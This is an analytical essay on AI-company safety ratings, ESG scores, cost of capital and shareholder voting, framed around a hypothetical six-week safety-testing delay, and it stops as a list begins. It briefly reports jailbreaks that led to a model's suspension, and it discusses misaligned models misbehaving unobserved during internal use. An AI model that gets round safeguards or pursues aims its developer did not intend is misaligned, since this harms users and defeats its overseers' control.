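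Three of the ten indicators for information sharing could reward companies for agreeing with the institute, which campaigns as well as rating companies. They cover whether a company answered the institute's own survey, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and how it engages with AI safety regulation. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, these three would make up 5% of the overall grade (three tenths of one sixth), which is too little to explain the rankings.

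The Future of Life Institute's views have more influence through its choice of domains. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, yet this domain makes up a sixth of the grade. Dropping it would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9 and leave the company first. The reviewers' own views probably have a similar effect. Several campaign on AI risk, which may make them harsh graders in general, but it is less obvious why that would make them favor one company over another.

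### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that finished last, objects that the Index penalizes open-weight developers, which publish a trained model's internal parameters for anyone to download and run. The objection has some merit. A company can filter requests and ban abusive users when its model runs on its own servers, but not when someone else runs a downloaded copy. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once the parameters are public.

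That indicator can't explain why Mistral is last, though. It is one of nine in the current harms domain. If indicators and domains are weighted equally, moving it from an F to an A+ would add 4.3 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.08 points, to the overall score. Mistral would rise from 0.33 to 0.41 and still be last. Three such changes would take it to 0.57, past DeepSeek but below xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish the weights of many models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. The reviewers mainly recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework and engage seriously with existential safety, and it could do both while continuing to release open weights.

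A lower grade for open weights may also be correct. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so six extra weeks of testing before release are worth more to the public than they would be for a model the company could withdraw. But outside researchers can examine an open model without asking permission, and the Index gives this benefit little explicit recognition. The nearest indicator, on support for external safety research, includes access to models among several other things.

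### Why Anthropic came first and was also "high risk"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that researchers and investors were raising concerns about the company. Sustainalytics had just given Anthropic a High ESG Risk Rating, the fourth of its five categories, between medium and severe.

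In an article for Morningstar, the parent company of the rater Sustainalytics, Lupu (2026) attributes Anthropic's rating mainly to its exposure to risks in product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics. Lupu thinks business ethics may prove the most important in the long term, because Anthropic depends on a few suppliers of computing power that are also its investors, partners or competitors. Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion in computing commitments involve providers with their own AI ambitions, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

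Part of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing rankings with absolute measures. A company can rank first among its peers and still be worrying. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with an overall grade of C+, and it received a D+ for existential safety. Sustainalytics' categories are absolute, so a "high risk" AI developer carries about as much unmanaged risk as a "high risk" oil company.

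The rest could come from measurement, scope or purpose. Measurement doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the two assessors reached broadly similar conclusions about Anthropic's safety work. Lupu credits the company with meaningful disclosures on safety, privacy and cybersecurity, and lists its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's safety framework), a board committee on safety and risk, and an outside certification of its AI governance. The Index's reviewers also liked the company's transparency and comparatively detailed framework.

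The Index's reviewers read Anthropic's safety framework more closely than Lupu, who treats it as a sign that the company has a formal system for managing risk. The reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks, asked for numerical thresholds in place of qualitative ones, and criticized a revision that weakened a commitment to pause. This difference in measurement doesn't explain the gap between the two assessments, because the closer reading produced harsher comments, yet the Index ranked Anthropic first.

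Differences in what the ratings cover explain more. Sustainalytics found less information about how Anthropic manages conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance, and none of the Index's 37 indicators covers conflicts with suppliers. Investors have good reason to care whether a company overpays one of its shareholders for computing power. This has little to do with how good the company's tests for biological weapons are, although a company with huge bills may be more reluctant to delay a product.

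Purpose is probably the main explanation. A Sustainalytics rating starts with exposure, which is high for any developer of frontier models. In a hypothetical comparison of two companies, 80% of each company's risk is manageable. The AI developer has 60 points of exposure and a decent management score of 55 out of 100, while the payroll software company has 25 points of exposure and a poor management score of 20.

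AI developer: 60 − (60 × 0.8 × 0.55) = 33.6

Payroll company: 25 − (25 × 0.8 × 0.20) = 21

The developer falls in the high band, which runs from 30 to 40, and the badly managed payroll company falls in the medium band. This result is sensible as a measure of how much of an investor's value is at risk, though it would make no sense as a ranking of which company tries hardest. If exposure is the main cause, other frontier developers should also score in or near the high band, including some with much worse safety grades than Anthropic's.

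Others at Morningstar take the same view of what an investor needs to know. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes a model going rogue as an operational risk that could harm investors through legal liability or tighter regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company's listing documents also focus on risks to investors and contain little about the risks to everyone else.

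A smaller complication is that the Index's evidence stopped on June 3, while Sustainalytics used data from mid-November. Between those dates, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into Anthropic, which Lupu cites. Anthropic's (2026) version history also lists new versions of its safety framework taking effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, so the Index's reviewers could not have graded the version in force when Sustainalytics issued its rating.

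A score driven by exposure is a problem for safety practice because a company can't do much about its exposure while it stays in the same business. A fund that refused to hold any company rated high would have to exclude the developer with the best safety grades. Better testing would make that developer eligible again only if it moved the score across the fund's cutoff. To cross it, the invented developer above would need to raise its overall management score from 55 to about 63.

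### What six more weeks of testing would do to each score

Suppose again that the managers postpone a launch by six weeks to test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The delay costs the company the same amount whichever assessment its investors read, but the benefit to the company varies a lot from one assessment to another.

The delay alone probably would not improve the developer's ESG rating, because there is no obvious indicator for it. Improving the written policy on release decisions could. Suppose product governance contributes 12 points (a subindustry score of 8 times a beta of 1.5) to the hypothetical developer's total exposure of 60, and 80% of those 12 points, or 9.6, are manageable. A better policy could raise one management indicator from "adequate" at 50 to "very strong" at 100. If that indicator makes up a tenth of the management score for the issue,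 the score rises by 5 percentage points and the developer's rating improves by 9.6 × 0.05, or about half a point. If the delay prevents an accident, it also keeps the rating from getting worse, but nobody sees that benefit.

The company could tell the rater about the delay in private, but only if the delay was too minor to move the share price. Sustainalytics relies mainly on public information and may also consider non-public information from a company, provided it is not material, meaning not important enough to influence investors.

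A company can gain more on the Index, if it publishes what it did with the time. This case calls for a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, and one of the six risk assessment indicators covers such trials. If a published trial raised the developer from a D to a B on that indicator, a gain of 2 points, the overall score would rise by 2 ÷ 6 ÷ 6, or about 0.06, assuming equal weights.

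An increase of 0.06 is tiny, but it can move a score across a grade boundary. In the Summer 2026 edition, it would have lifted Anthropic from C+ to B-, OpenAI from C to C+ and xAI from F to D-, and left the other six developers' grades unchanged. Whether the same careful decision earns a developer a higher grade therefore depends largely on how close its score already was to the next boundary.

| Assessment | Main question | Delay kept secret | Delay with published test results |
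|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainalytics, ESG rating | How much company value is at risk? | No change | Little or no change |
| Sustainalytics, six dimensions | Which of the two developers can investors trust? | No change | Could help on risk and safety, and on transparency |
| Caldecott and Thomä | Does the company make society less stable? | No change | Could count in its favor, but there is no single score |
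| CSIRO and Alphinity | How well does the company govern AI? | Could come up if an investor asks | Could come up if an investor asks |
| AI Company Data Initiative | How does the company govern the AI it uses? | No change | Probably no change |
| Future of Life Institute, Index | How responsible is the developer? | No change unless it tells the institute | Small rise, sometimes a better grade |

A company that wanted credit for the delay would therefore have to publish its test results. This incentive is useful because outsiders can check and criticize published tests. But a developer could more easily launch on schedule and publish the results of whatever testing it had already done, and assessors would have trouble telling whether six more weeks of testing would have changed the results.

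### What outsiders cannot see

Companies control what they disclose, so the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The Index does not grade spending on security for model weights because companies rarely disclose it, so a developer that has excellent security but doesn't publicize it would look much like one that has none.

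Limited disclosure also makes it harder for ESG analysts to rate AI companies. Sustainalytics suggests that it may be keeping the controversy ratings of private companies low. A system that counts known incidents can make a company that discloses little look safe. A developer that publishes accounts of its own failures may get a better grade for information sharing in the Index but a longer list of incidents at an ESG rater.

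The largest gap concerns models that a company has built but not released. Staff often use a new model for months before customers do, to write code or help with research on the next model. The Index's risk assessment domain covers companies' current flagship models. Another indicator covers monitoring and control during internal use, and the reviewers urged OpenAI to evaluate risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards. But only three of the survey's 35 questions concern internal deployment, compared with 16 on whistleblowing, and four of the nine companies did not answer it.

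Outsiders have the least evidence about how AI companies use their own models, and some of the worst risks may arise from that use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. For the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about or expects only in particular contexts, it judges such harm more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use.

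It also complicates the six-week delay. If the managers postponed the public launch while several thousand employees kept using the model, the company would have more time to make sure that a stranger can't use it to make a weapon. But the delay would not stop the model from misbehaving on the company's own systems, and might lengthen the time it can do so unobserved. An assessor who knew only the launch date would count all six weeks as caution.

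Companies can close part of this gap themselves. Anthropic's report covers unreleased models and describes the review that takes place before internal deployment. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. This is an interesting experiment, but it does not replace review by an outsider with access. Few investors could check a report like this without expert help, and the company decides what goes into it.

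Outside evaluators can do better when they have access and can publish without permission. Caldecott reports that two of the evaluators Anthropic names, METR and SecureBio, may publish their findings without the company's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. An investor who wanted to know whether a developer used its six weeks for testing would learn more from one such evaluator than from another ESG rating compiled from the same public documents.

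## Whether a poor rating makes capital more expensive

Investors who avoid badly rated companies often hope to raise those companies' cost of capital, which is the return investors require before they fund a company. If a poor safety record made funding more expensive, managers would have a reason to care about safety even if they ignored shareholders' letters. The theory is sound, but estimates of the effect's size vary greatly.

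### From a sold share to a canceled data center

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $10 a share every year forever. Investors who want an 8% return will pay $125 a share (10 ÷ 0.08). Some of them then see a poor rating and sell. The company's business hasn't changed, so the price has to fall to attract other buyers. At $122, the same $10 is a return of about 8.2%, which is the company's new cost of capital. A data center that would earn 8.1% a year was worth building before the sale but no longer is. This is how the growth channel would slow a poorly rated company.

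Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this logic but think the price barely has to fall. The buyers get the same profits as before, so they want a discount only because holding more of one kind of company than they would otherwise choose makes their portfolios a little riskier. If the shunned shares mostly rise and fall with all the others, the extra risk is small and so is the discount.

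Selling could also work by bringing in new owners who push the company to behave better. Berk and van Binsbergen consider this unlikely, because investors who sell over a company's conduct probably care more about it than the buyers do. Selling in protest may therefore give votes to people who are less interested in safety.

### Berk and van Binsbergen's formula

Their model compares a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares. The refusal widens the gap between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies by approximately

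change in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, which Berk and van Binsbergen set at its historical 6%. The other three inputs describe the screen:

- γ is the fraction of investors' money that follows the screen. They use 2%, the share of mutual fund assets in ESG funds.
- V is the shunned companies' share of the market's value. They use 27%, the share of a broad US index that its "socially responsible" version leaves out.
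- ρ is the correlation between returns on the shunned companies and on the rest, which they measure at 0.93.

γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of screening money to the money that has to absorb the shares. (1 − ρ²) is the part of the shunned shares' movements that is uncorrelated with the rest of the market. The inputs give an increase in the cost of capital of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. A company raising $50 billion would pay about $2.2 million more a year.

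The first three rows below are Berk and van Binsbergen's own cases, and the last two apply the same formula to larger amounts of screening money.

| Case | γ | V | ρ | Increase, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Highest industry estimate of screening money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Only companies that no socially conscious fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
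| Half of all money | 50% | 27% | 0.93 | about 22 |
| Four fifths of all money | 80% | 27% | 0.93 | about 88 |

"The Impact of Impact Investing" concludes that investors who screen companies would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect on the cost of capital. The paper also examines what happened to share prices when companies entered or left an index of socially responsible companies. Prices rose by an average of 0.24% on entry, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

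### Replies to the formula

The formula treats the shunned companies as one basket that makes up a quarter of the stock market, but a single AI developer is harder to replace in a portfolio. The full version multiplies the result by the ratio of the shunned shares' variance to the market's. Berk and van Binsbergen drop this term because the ratio is about 1 for their basket, but it wouldn't be for one developer. An invented company that makes up 3% of the market, has a correlation of 0.5 with the rest, and is three times as volatile as the market would have a ratio of 9. If investors with 2% of the money shunned it, its cost of capital would rise by about 2.5 basis points. That is more than five times the main estimate, but it comes to only $12.5 million a year on $50 billion of new money.

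A stronger reply is that a tiny percentage of a huge company's value can be a lot of money. In the simple case of a share that pays the same amount forever, raising the required return from 8% to 8.0044% lowers the price by 0.055%. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $960 million. If a six-week delay for safety tests cost $50 million in sales and got the company off the list of shunned shares, shareholders would gain far more than they lost. The reform channel could therefore give a very large company a reason to change even if the growth channel were negligible. But the delay would have to change the company's rating, which it probably wouldn't, and managers would have to believe in a price effect too small for anyone to observe.

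Managers act on the cost of capital they think they face, which may differ from what market prices imply. *The Power of ESG Labels* (Davani, 2024) compared US companies just above and just below the scores that separate MSCI's "Leader", "Average" and "Laggard" labels. Companies that close to a cutoff should be much alike apart from the label. Leaders had more ESG-minded institutional owners than similar Average companies, and their managers reported a lower cost of capital. Laggards also had more of these owners and a lower reported cost of capital than similar Average companies.

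Davani suggests that some investors buy poor performers to improve them and profit when the label changes. If so, a bad label can make capital look cheaper to managers, the opposite of what a fund that sells in protest wants. The cost of capital implied by market prices did not change in either group, which supports Berk and van Binsbergen.

Davani cites other studies, which disagree on whether companies with good ESG records have cheaper capital, more expensive capital, or no difference. MSCI reported in 2024 that companies with higher MSCI ratings have historically had lower costs of capital, according to Eco-Business' *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*. MSCI sells the ratings, and the result is a correlation. A well-run, profitable company might get both good ratings and cheap loans without either causing the other.

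### What happened after 4,679 rating changes

*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* is the most useful single test because it examines both investors' holdings and companies' conduct after the same rating changes. It covers 4,679 changes in MSCI's ratings of 3,665 listed US companies between 2013 and 2020. It compares companies before and after a change with companies whose ratings had not changed at the time.

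ESG funds' ownership showed no unusual trend in the year before a rating change, which makes it less likely that something else caused both the rating change and the change in ownership. The effect on ownership remained when the researchers controlled for media scandals, and it disappeared when they replaced the real rating-change dates with random ones.

ESG funds did respond to the ratings. Two years after a downgrade, they owned 13.1% less of the company than they had a month before it, and two years after an upgrade, they owned 17.1% more. They moved slowly, and the decline after downgrades became statistically clear only in the seventh month. A score that barely crossed a grade boundary had about the same effect as one that went far past it. Whether the company's own practices had changed much also made no detectable difference. The researchers infer that fund managers were mainly complying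 with mandates, such as a minimum average grade for the portfolio. Such a fund would treat a developer downgraded for careless testing much like one downgraded because its competitors had improved.

In the year after a downgrade, a company's shares also returned 2.37% less than they otherwise would have, and the shortfall reached 3.78% after 19 months. Upgrades raised returns, but by less and more slowly.

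Companies' capital spending didn't change significantly in the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade, so the study doesn't support the growth channel. Companies improved their governance practices after a downgrade, but not their environmental or social practices. Their governance practices worsened after an upgrade.

The decline in governance scores after upgrades may not mean much, because unusually high scores tend to fall back. Just after an upgrade, companies averaged 6.19 out of 10, well above the sample average of 5.34. This explanation fits the improvement after downgrades less well, since those companies started at 5.22, close to the average, and the improvement reversed a decline over the previous year. The researchers warn that governance scores also feed into the ratings, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

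Companies choose governance reforms possibly because these are the cheapest way to regain a grade and because ordinary shareholders like them too. An AI developer that followed this pattern would add an independent director much more readily than it would postpone a model.

### Why such small sales go with such large price falls

The sales by ESG funds look far too small to explain the fall in prices. ESG funds owned an average of 0.063% of each company in the sample. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, cutting a stake of that size by 13.1% would mean selling about $144 million of shares. A 2.37% fall in the company's value would be about $41 billion, nearly 290 times as much.

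That average counts small companies as heavily as large ones. ESG funds owned $71 billion of the $36 trillion that the companies were worth in September 2020, or about 0.2%, which is a better guide for a very large company. At that percentage, the funds would sell about $450 million of stock, and the fall in the company's value would still be about ninety times as large. If their sales alone caused the fall, selling 1% of a company would eliminate most of its value.

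Statistical error can't explain a gap this wide. The study's margin of error puts the one-year fall between roughly 0.9% and 3.8%, and even 0.9% of $1.75 trillion is about $16 billion. More plausibly, investors outside the labeled ESG funds may also sell after a downgrade, as the researchers suggest, or the downgrade may reflect real news about the business that other investors are reacting to at the same time. The controls for scandals make the second explanation less likely, but a company's prospects can worsen without a scandal.

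Ratings can move stock prices without any news. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022) showed this in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* by studying what happened after Sustainalytics reversed its scale so that lower scores were better. Morningstar and Yahoo Finance began showing the new scores in October 2019. Microsoft's went from 75 to 13.8, though both were good scores on their respective scales.

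Many small investors apparently mistook the lower numbers for downgrades. Companies with larger drops had lower returns, by about one percentage point a month for a typical difference in drop size. This held even among companies whose rank had stayed the same or improved. Small investors on the trading app Robinhood sold these shares, while mutual funds and other institutions did not react.

Prices recovered within five months. In the meantime, some of the affected companies bought back their own shares, which is a sensible response to a temporarily low price but doesn't improve safety. The MSCI effect lasted much longer, so this kind of confusion probably doesn't explain it. Steady selling by a wider group of investors could explain it, and so could bad news that spread slowly.

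The 2.37% also may not apply to companies as large as the leading AI developers. The median company in the MSCI study was worth about $2.4 billion, and 95% of the observations came from companies worth less than about $51 billion. At the median company, 2.37% is about $56 million. If managers faced a loss of that size, it is odd that they made no detectable improvements to environmental or social practices. Perhaps improvements would have cost more than that, or managers didn't connect the lower price with the rating.

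Just as strikingly, companies didn't measurably cut their capital spending. If the 2.37% fall were permanent, the cost of capital for the company in the simple example would rise from 8% to about 8.19%, an increase more than forty times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate.

### What ratings do to borrowing

ESG ratings may affect how companies raise money more than how they spend it. *Is ESG a Sideshow?* (Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova, 2025) found that US companies with higher ESG scores later issued more shares and reduced their net borrowing by a similar amount. They did not spend more on equipment or accumulate other non-cash assets. The environmental part of the score accounted for the whole effect, so the study provides no evidence that better governance scores helped companies raise money.

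Kräussl and colleagues also found a problem with the data that many researchers use. Rating firms sometimes restate old scores, and a study that uses the restated scores can wrongly conclude that higher ratings lead companies to expand. To avoid this, Kräussl and colleagues reconstructed the ratings that investors could see at the time. Their result agrees with the MSCI study on capital spending, which makes it harder to attribute either result to the method used.

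Lenders may react more strongly than shareholders. In *Do Debt Investors Care about ESG Ratings?*, Steffen describes initial results from work with Kornelia Fabisik and Larissa Schaefer on another change in a rating firm's method, which led to far more downgrades than upgrades. Afterwards, the spread on downgraded companies' loans, which is the interest charged above a benchmark rate, rose by about 12.5% relative to other companies' loans. An increase of that size would raise a spread of 2 percentage points to 2.25, adding $25 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion loan.

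The increase came from an extra premium that lenders demanded, especially from companies already short of money, rather than from a higher risk of default. Spreads also rose for unrated private companies in the industries most affected, so an unlisted developer such as OpenAI might be affected too. Steffen posted these early findings before the team had a draft to circulate. They come from trading in existing loans, so a borrower would pay the higher spread only when it next borrowed.

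### When more expensive capital makes conduct worse

Raising a company's cost of capital could even backfire. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how companies' environmental impact changed when their financing costs did. More expensive capital made heavily polluting companies pollute much more, while cheaper capital did little to improve companies that were already green. Shifting money from heavily polluting companies to green ones could therefore increase pollution overall.

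Hartzmark and Shue add that a 1% change in a heavy polluter's emissions matters far more than a 100% change in a typical green company's. Yet sustainable investors tend to reward percentage reductions and usually keep excluding a heavy polluter that has made a small, difficult improvement. Similarly, a fund that holds only the AI developer with the best safety grades could give the worst developer little reason to make its first serious improvement, even if that improvement would prevent the most harm.

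A higher cost of capital could discourage an AI company from delaying a launch for safety reasons, because it reduces the present value of future savings. Suppose that a six-week delay costs $50 million now and saves the developer an expected $80 million in legal damages five years later. With an 8% cost of capital, the saving is worth about $54 million today, so the delay is worthwhile. At 10%, it is worth just under $50 million, so launching on time is financially better. A developer that is running out of cash may be even less willing to wait.

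Pollution is an imperfect guide to AI, though. A careless developer that can't afford its next data center may build a less capable and possibly less dangerous model. Total harm depends on how much the developer's models are used and how harmful each use is. If more expensive capital reduced use by 5% but made each use 10% more harmful, total harm would rise by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). If it reduced use by 20% instead, total harm would fall by 12%. Nobody has measured either effect for an AI company.

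### A shrinking pool of ESG money

The amount of money behind ESG screens has been falling. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that funds with ESG or environmental themes took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. Republican politicians have attacked ESG investing, and large American investors have reduced their pressure on companies. However, Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital says that investors in Europe still ask about emissions.

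Flows alone do not show what fraction of the market ESG funds now own, because stock prices have changed too. But if that fraction fell from the 2% Berk and van Binsbergen used to 1%, their formula would raise the cost of capital by only about 0.22 basis points for the companies these funds avoid.

Companies preparing to sell shares seem to have become less concerned with showing investors a good environmental record. The ride-hailing company Lyft bought carbon offsets and promised to use only renewable energy before its 2019 listing. In August 2026, with listings in prospect, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its emissions or published a sustainability report, though both were preparing to report emissions under a California law. They would presumably have published something earlier if they had expected waiting to make capital much more expensive. This evidence concerns climate,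 and investors may care more about the safety of an AI company's main product. Trillium Asset Management, a sustainable investor, was still reviewing whether OpenAI and Anthropic met its criteria.

### SpaceX and the lowest possible rating

SpaceX became an AI developer by acquiring xAI in February 2026. Its AI business runs the Colossus data centers around Memphis on gas turbines, some of which lacked clean air permits in August. Raimonde and Maxwell report that Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use the data centers. On June 11, the day before SpaceX's shares began trading, MSCI gave the company its lowest grade, CCC. SpaceX scored 3.2 out of 10 for governance and 1 out of 10 for controversies.

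Eco-Business reports concerns about Elon Musk's extra voting power and about provisions that make it harder for shareholders to challenge management, but none about how xAI tests its models. Musk replied, "Unfortunately, electric rockets are impossible."

SpaceX then completed the largest initial public offering up to that time. Published totals differ because the offering grew after it was priced. The company first raised $75 billion by selling about 555.6 million shares at $135 each. Its banks then used a "greenshoe" option to buy additional shares, which brought the total to $85.7 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026).

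The offering valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion. Its shares rose as high as $225 and then fell more than 30% from that peak as investors considered its spending plans, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale*. A rating effect of 2% or 3% would be impossible to detect amid price swings this large.

The CCC rating was also unlikely to keep SpaceX out of the major stock indexes, including MSCI's own. The S&P 500 left SpaceX out at first, but because of the company's short trading history, limited supply of public shares and lack of sustained profits.

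Lenders were more cautious. SpaceX attracted nearly $90 billion of orders for the $25 billion of bonds it sold later in June (Quartz, 2026), but its ten-year bonds paid 1.4 percentage points more than US Treasuries, about 0.4 points more than the debt of similarly rated companies (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The extra 0.4 points costs SpaceX about $24 million a year on its $6 billion of ten-year bonds.

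Lenders had ordinary financial reasons to worry, so the CCC rating may not account for the full 0.4-point gap. The previous year, SpaceX had spent $14.12 billion more than it brought in, and one analyst expected the shortfall to reach $28 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). Even if Steffen's 12.5% applied here, it would add only about an eighth of a point to a normal spread of one point, leaving more than two thirds of the gap unexplained.

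Joining SpaceX made xAI's debt cheaper. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* reports that the bonds refinanced borrowing by xAI and the social network X, and that the combined group's yearly interest bill fell from $1.8 billion to $1.5 billion even though it owed more. All three major credit rating firms had judged SpaceX a solid enough borrower for an investment-grade rating, which evidently mattered far more to lenders than its ESG grade. Still, one case can't rule out that a higher ESG grade would have let SpaceX raise money on slightly better terms.

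### Whether safety incidents move valuations more

A safety incident might get investors' attention even when a rating does not. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a more powerful version, Mythos 5, because of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. DW reported that the order covered some of Anthropic's staff and that the company suspended both models worldwide. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that rival models shared them.

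Anthropic was still private, so it had no share price. The nearest substitute was a futures contract that tracked what traders expected the shares to be worth. It fell 3.7% the next day, according to LCX. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's previous funding round, that would be a loss of about $36 billion. The contract's one-day drop was larger than the 2.37% associated with MSCI downgrades over a year. But traders held only about $8.6 million of these contracts, so a few traders could have moved the price.

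*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, found that the ban affected the low end of Anthropic's forecast valuation more than the middle. The low estimate of Anthropic's value three months after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, while the middle estimate rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because SpaceX had just listed at a high price. The government lifted the order on June 30, Fable 5 returned the next day, and the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they are consistent with the suspension making a bad result more likely and its end removing most of that risk.

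The order is only loosely comparable to a downgrade, because it took Anthropic's best public model off the market. Investors were reacting to lost sales and to learning that the government could do it again. The case doesn't show that they would have reacted to the same jailbreak if the government had ignored it.

The suspension led Anthropic to add a classifier, a program that screens for misuse, before Fable 5 returned. The classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The government's order gave the company a much more direct reason to add it than its valuation did. The threat of another order might also affect other developers. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue.

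That threat could matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to spend six more weeks on tests. A 1% chance of losing $36 billion in value is an expected loss of $360 million, about seven times the $50 million cost of the delay. Even if three quarters of the loss later reversed, the remaining expected loss of $90 million would justify waiting, provided the tests would have found the problem.

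Ratings have no comparable force, and ordinary market movements can easily hide any effect they have. After Anthropic listed in November, it lost nearly $500 billion of market value in four trading days. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) attributes the fall to rising Treasury yields, the company's two share classes and a gap in its profits. A $41 billion loss spread over a year would be about a twelfth as large. Managers could hardly notice it in the share price, so investors who object to a launch would have to tell them directly.

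## What shareholder votes and private engagement achieve

Investors who want a developer to spend six more weeks on tests can ask for the delay in a private meeting or through a shareholder vote. The 2020 review by Kölbel and colleagues found better evidence that such requests work than it found for any other method investors use. But nearly all of that evidence comes from other industries, and founders can outvote all other shareholders at most of the leading AI developers.

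### How a shareholder proposal works

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, lets qualifying shareholders put a proposal in a company's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. Most shareholders don't attend the meeting and instead fill in a proxy card to instruct someone else how to vote for them. A proposal on the card therefore reaches every shareholder at little cost to its sponsor. The company can leave a proposal out on certain grounds, for example if it concerns ordinary business.

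Even a majority vote usually doesn't bind the board, and majorities are rare. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that shareholders had passed 36 of the 425 proposals they had voted on by the time of its count.

A proposal can matter even if it fails or never reaches a vote. Sponsors often withdraw one after the company agrees to part of what they want. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that by June 30, 2026, sponsors had withdrawn 54 of the 275 environmental and social proposals filed that year (20%), compared with 132 of 482 (27%) a year earlier. Mishra suggests that companies have become less willing to negotiate because they expect such proposals to get few votes.

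A company that ignores its shareholders also risks a campaign against its directors. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026), a notice on the responsible-investment network's website, describes one such campaign. The campaigners blamed the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Rubinstein sat, for Amazon's decision to leave out several shareholder proposals. An Amazon director who doesn't get more votes for than against must offer to resign, but the board can refuse the resignation.

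Shareholder proposals are a poor way to delay a particular launch because shareholders vote on them at annual meetings. Amazon held its 2026 meeting on May 20 and set a deadline of December 10, 2026 for proposals for the 2027 meeting. A model six weeks from release in December would have been on sale for months before anyone voted. A useful proposal would have to concern how the company makes launch decisions. Shareholders could request a yearly report on which launches the company postponed for safety tests and who had the authority to postpone them.

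### Why voting could beat selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, offer the main theoretical argument for voting. In their model, a company can pay a cost d to avoid doing harm h to the rest of the world. Each shareholder puts some weight λ on other people's welfare, where 0 means complete selfishness and 1 means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the safer choice if

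λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The right side of the condition is the shareholder's own loss, and the bracket on the left is the gain to everyone else minus the other shareholders' losses. For someone with a small, diversified portfolio, s is close to zero, so the personal loss almost disappears and the condition becomes h > d, which is the same test a benevolent planner would use. If most shareholders care about others even slightly, a vote gives the best result for society.

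Broccardo and colleagues use the example of DuPont, which in 1984 chose not to spend $19 million on incineration that would have prevented pollution costing society $350 million. Incineration would have cost an investor with a $500,000 portfolio spread across the US market about 19 cents. It would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, $3.8 million. The family would have preferred to pollute unless it valued a stranger's dollar at more than about one cent. The calculation is hypothetical, since Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

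The same formula applies to the six-week delay. In the earlier example, waiting costs the developer $45 million, after allowing for the legal damages it avoids, and spares other people $95 million in expected harm. If the company waits, an investor who owns a hundred-millionth of it loses 45 cents, while everyone else gains $50 million. That investor will vote to wait even if a stranger's dollar is worth only a millionth of a cent to him. A founder who owns 15% loses $6.75 million, while everyone else gains about $57 million, so he will vote to wait only if a stranger's dollar is worth at least 12 cents to him. A founder may well care that much, and some AI founders say they care a great deal.

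Selling works less well than voting in the model because only the most concerned investors sell, and selfish investors buy some of their shares. If even the most concerned investors aren't willing to pay most of the cleanup cost themselves, nobody sells and nothing changes. Selling can also push companies into changes that cost more than the harm they prevent. But if most shareholders are entirely selfish, voting has no effect on harm, and selling becomes the better strategy.

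Several of the assumptions behind this result fail at AI companies:

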